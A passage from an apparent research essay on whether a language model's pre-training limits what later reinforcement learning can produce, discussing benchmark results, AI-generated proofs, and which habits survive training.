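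An example shows why punishing wrong answers might preserve variety. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 90% of the time, a familiar correct one 9% and a rare correct one 1%. If training cuts the wrong answer to 50% and the other two keep their proportions, the rare correct answer rises to 5%. If training instead raises the familiar correct answer to 50% and the other two keep their proportions, the rare one falls to about 0.5%.

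Across six mathematics benchmarks, the brief first phase raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy from 55.8% with GRPO alone to 57.5%. The best competing algorithm reached 57.0%. Hiding the question seems to matter, because the same phase with the question visible lowered the average to 54.4%. Using only correct answers in this phase made the model worse. Tan and colleagues report a higher pass@k than GRPO for most values of k up to 256, but they don't compare it with the starting model, so their method may widen the search without getting past the bound set by pre-training.

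### Proofs that no person had found

In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis with an AI-generated proof (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026). The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for n variables so that a set of short logical conditions all hold. It states that any algorithm for this problem needs time that grows exponentially with n. OpenAI's model found an algorithm whose time grows roughly as exp(n/√log n), according to Aaronson (2026). The exponent divided by n shrinks towards zero as n grows, which the hypothesis rules out.

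A month later, OpenAI claimed that its AI had proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4 (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). Many researchers had expected it to be 2.

These proofs show that an AI system can do more than repeat what people have already written, but they don't refute the bound that Yue and colleagues propose, which concerns what a particular starting model would produce in a practical number of attempts. A new proof can consist of familiar steps in an order that nobody had tried. To use one as evidence against the bound, researchers would have to sample the pre-trained model many times, with the same tools and amount of computation, and see whether it ever found the proof.

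Other results from the same months look more like evidence for a bound. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave recent models tasks from its own work. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. A narrow pre-trained prior could cause this, but so could later training that rewards quick success, or poor judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing. Neither the proofs nor Epoch AI's tests isolate the effect of pre-training.

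### What later training leaves in place

A prior can limit a model's search long after pre-training only if later training doesn't erase it. Some habits clearly survive. Models often stop to check their work after reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues cite three studies from 2025 that trace this habit to the starting models, though developers at first thought reinforcement learning had produced it.

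Abdulsalam and colleagues tested this more directly with the formal language, changing one feature of the pre-training and keeping the later training the same. The networks that had rarely seen contractions in succession during pre-training still lacked reliable shortcuts after reinforcement learning. Pre-training therefore had a lasting effect, although longer training or a different reward might have overcome it.

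Training can also remove abilities. ProRL's model could still solve 93% of the questions that its starting model could solve, and the 14-billion-weight models could still solve 99%. But in another training run, Wu and colleagues found that the number of olympiad problems the model could no longer solve grew from 22 after 30 steps to 61 after 300, while the number it could newly solve fell from 13 to 5. New abilities didn't always last either. On two other benchmarks, the model solved more problems midway through training than at the start, and fewer at the end.

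These are mostly skills that the reward measures. A disposition that doesn't affect the reward may last longer. With a KL penalty, the best policy keeps the pre-trained model's odds between any two answers that earn the same reward. Suppose a pre-trained model writes working code with a security flaw three times as often as working code without one, and the tests don't check for the flaw. Further training would make working code more common, but at the optimum three-quarters of it would still have the flaw. The same applies to a good habit, such as explaining what the code does.

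In practice, training may stop short of that optimum, and without a penalty the odds can rise or fall as rewards for other behaviors change the shared weights. Researchers could measure this by pre-training two copies of a model on texts that differ only in the disposition in question, giving both the same later training, and counting how often each copy still shows it.
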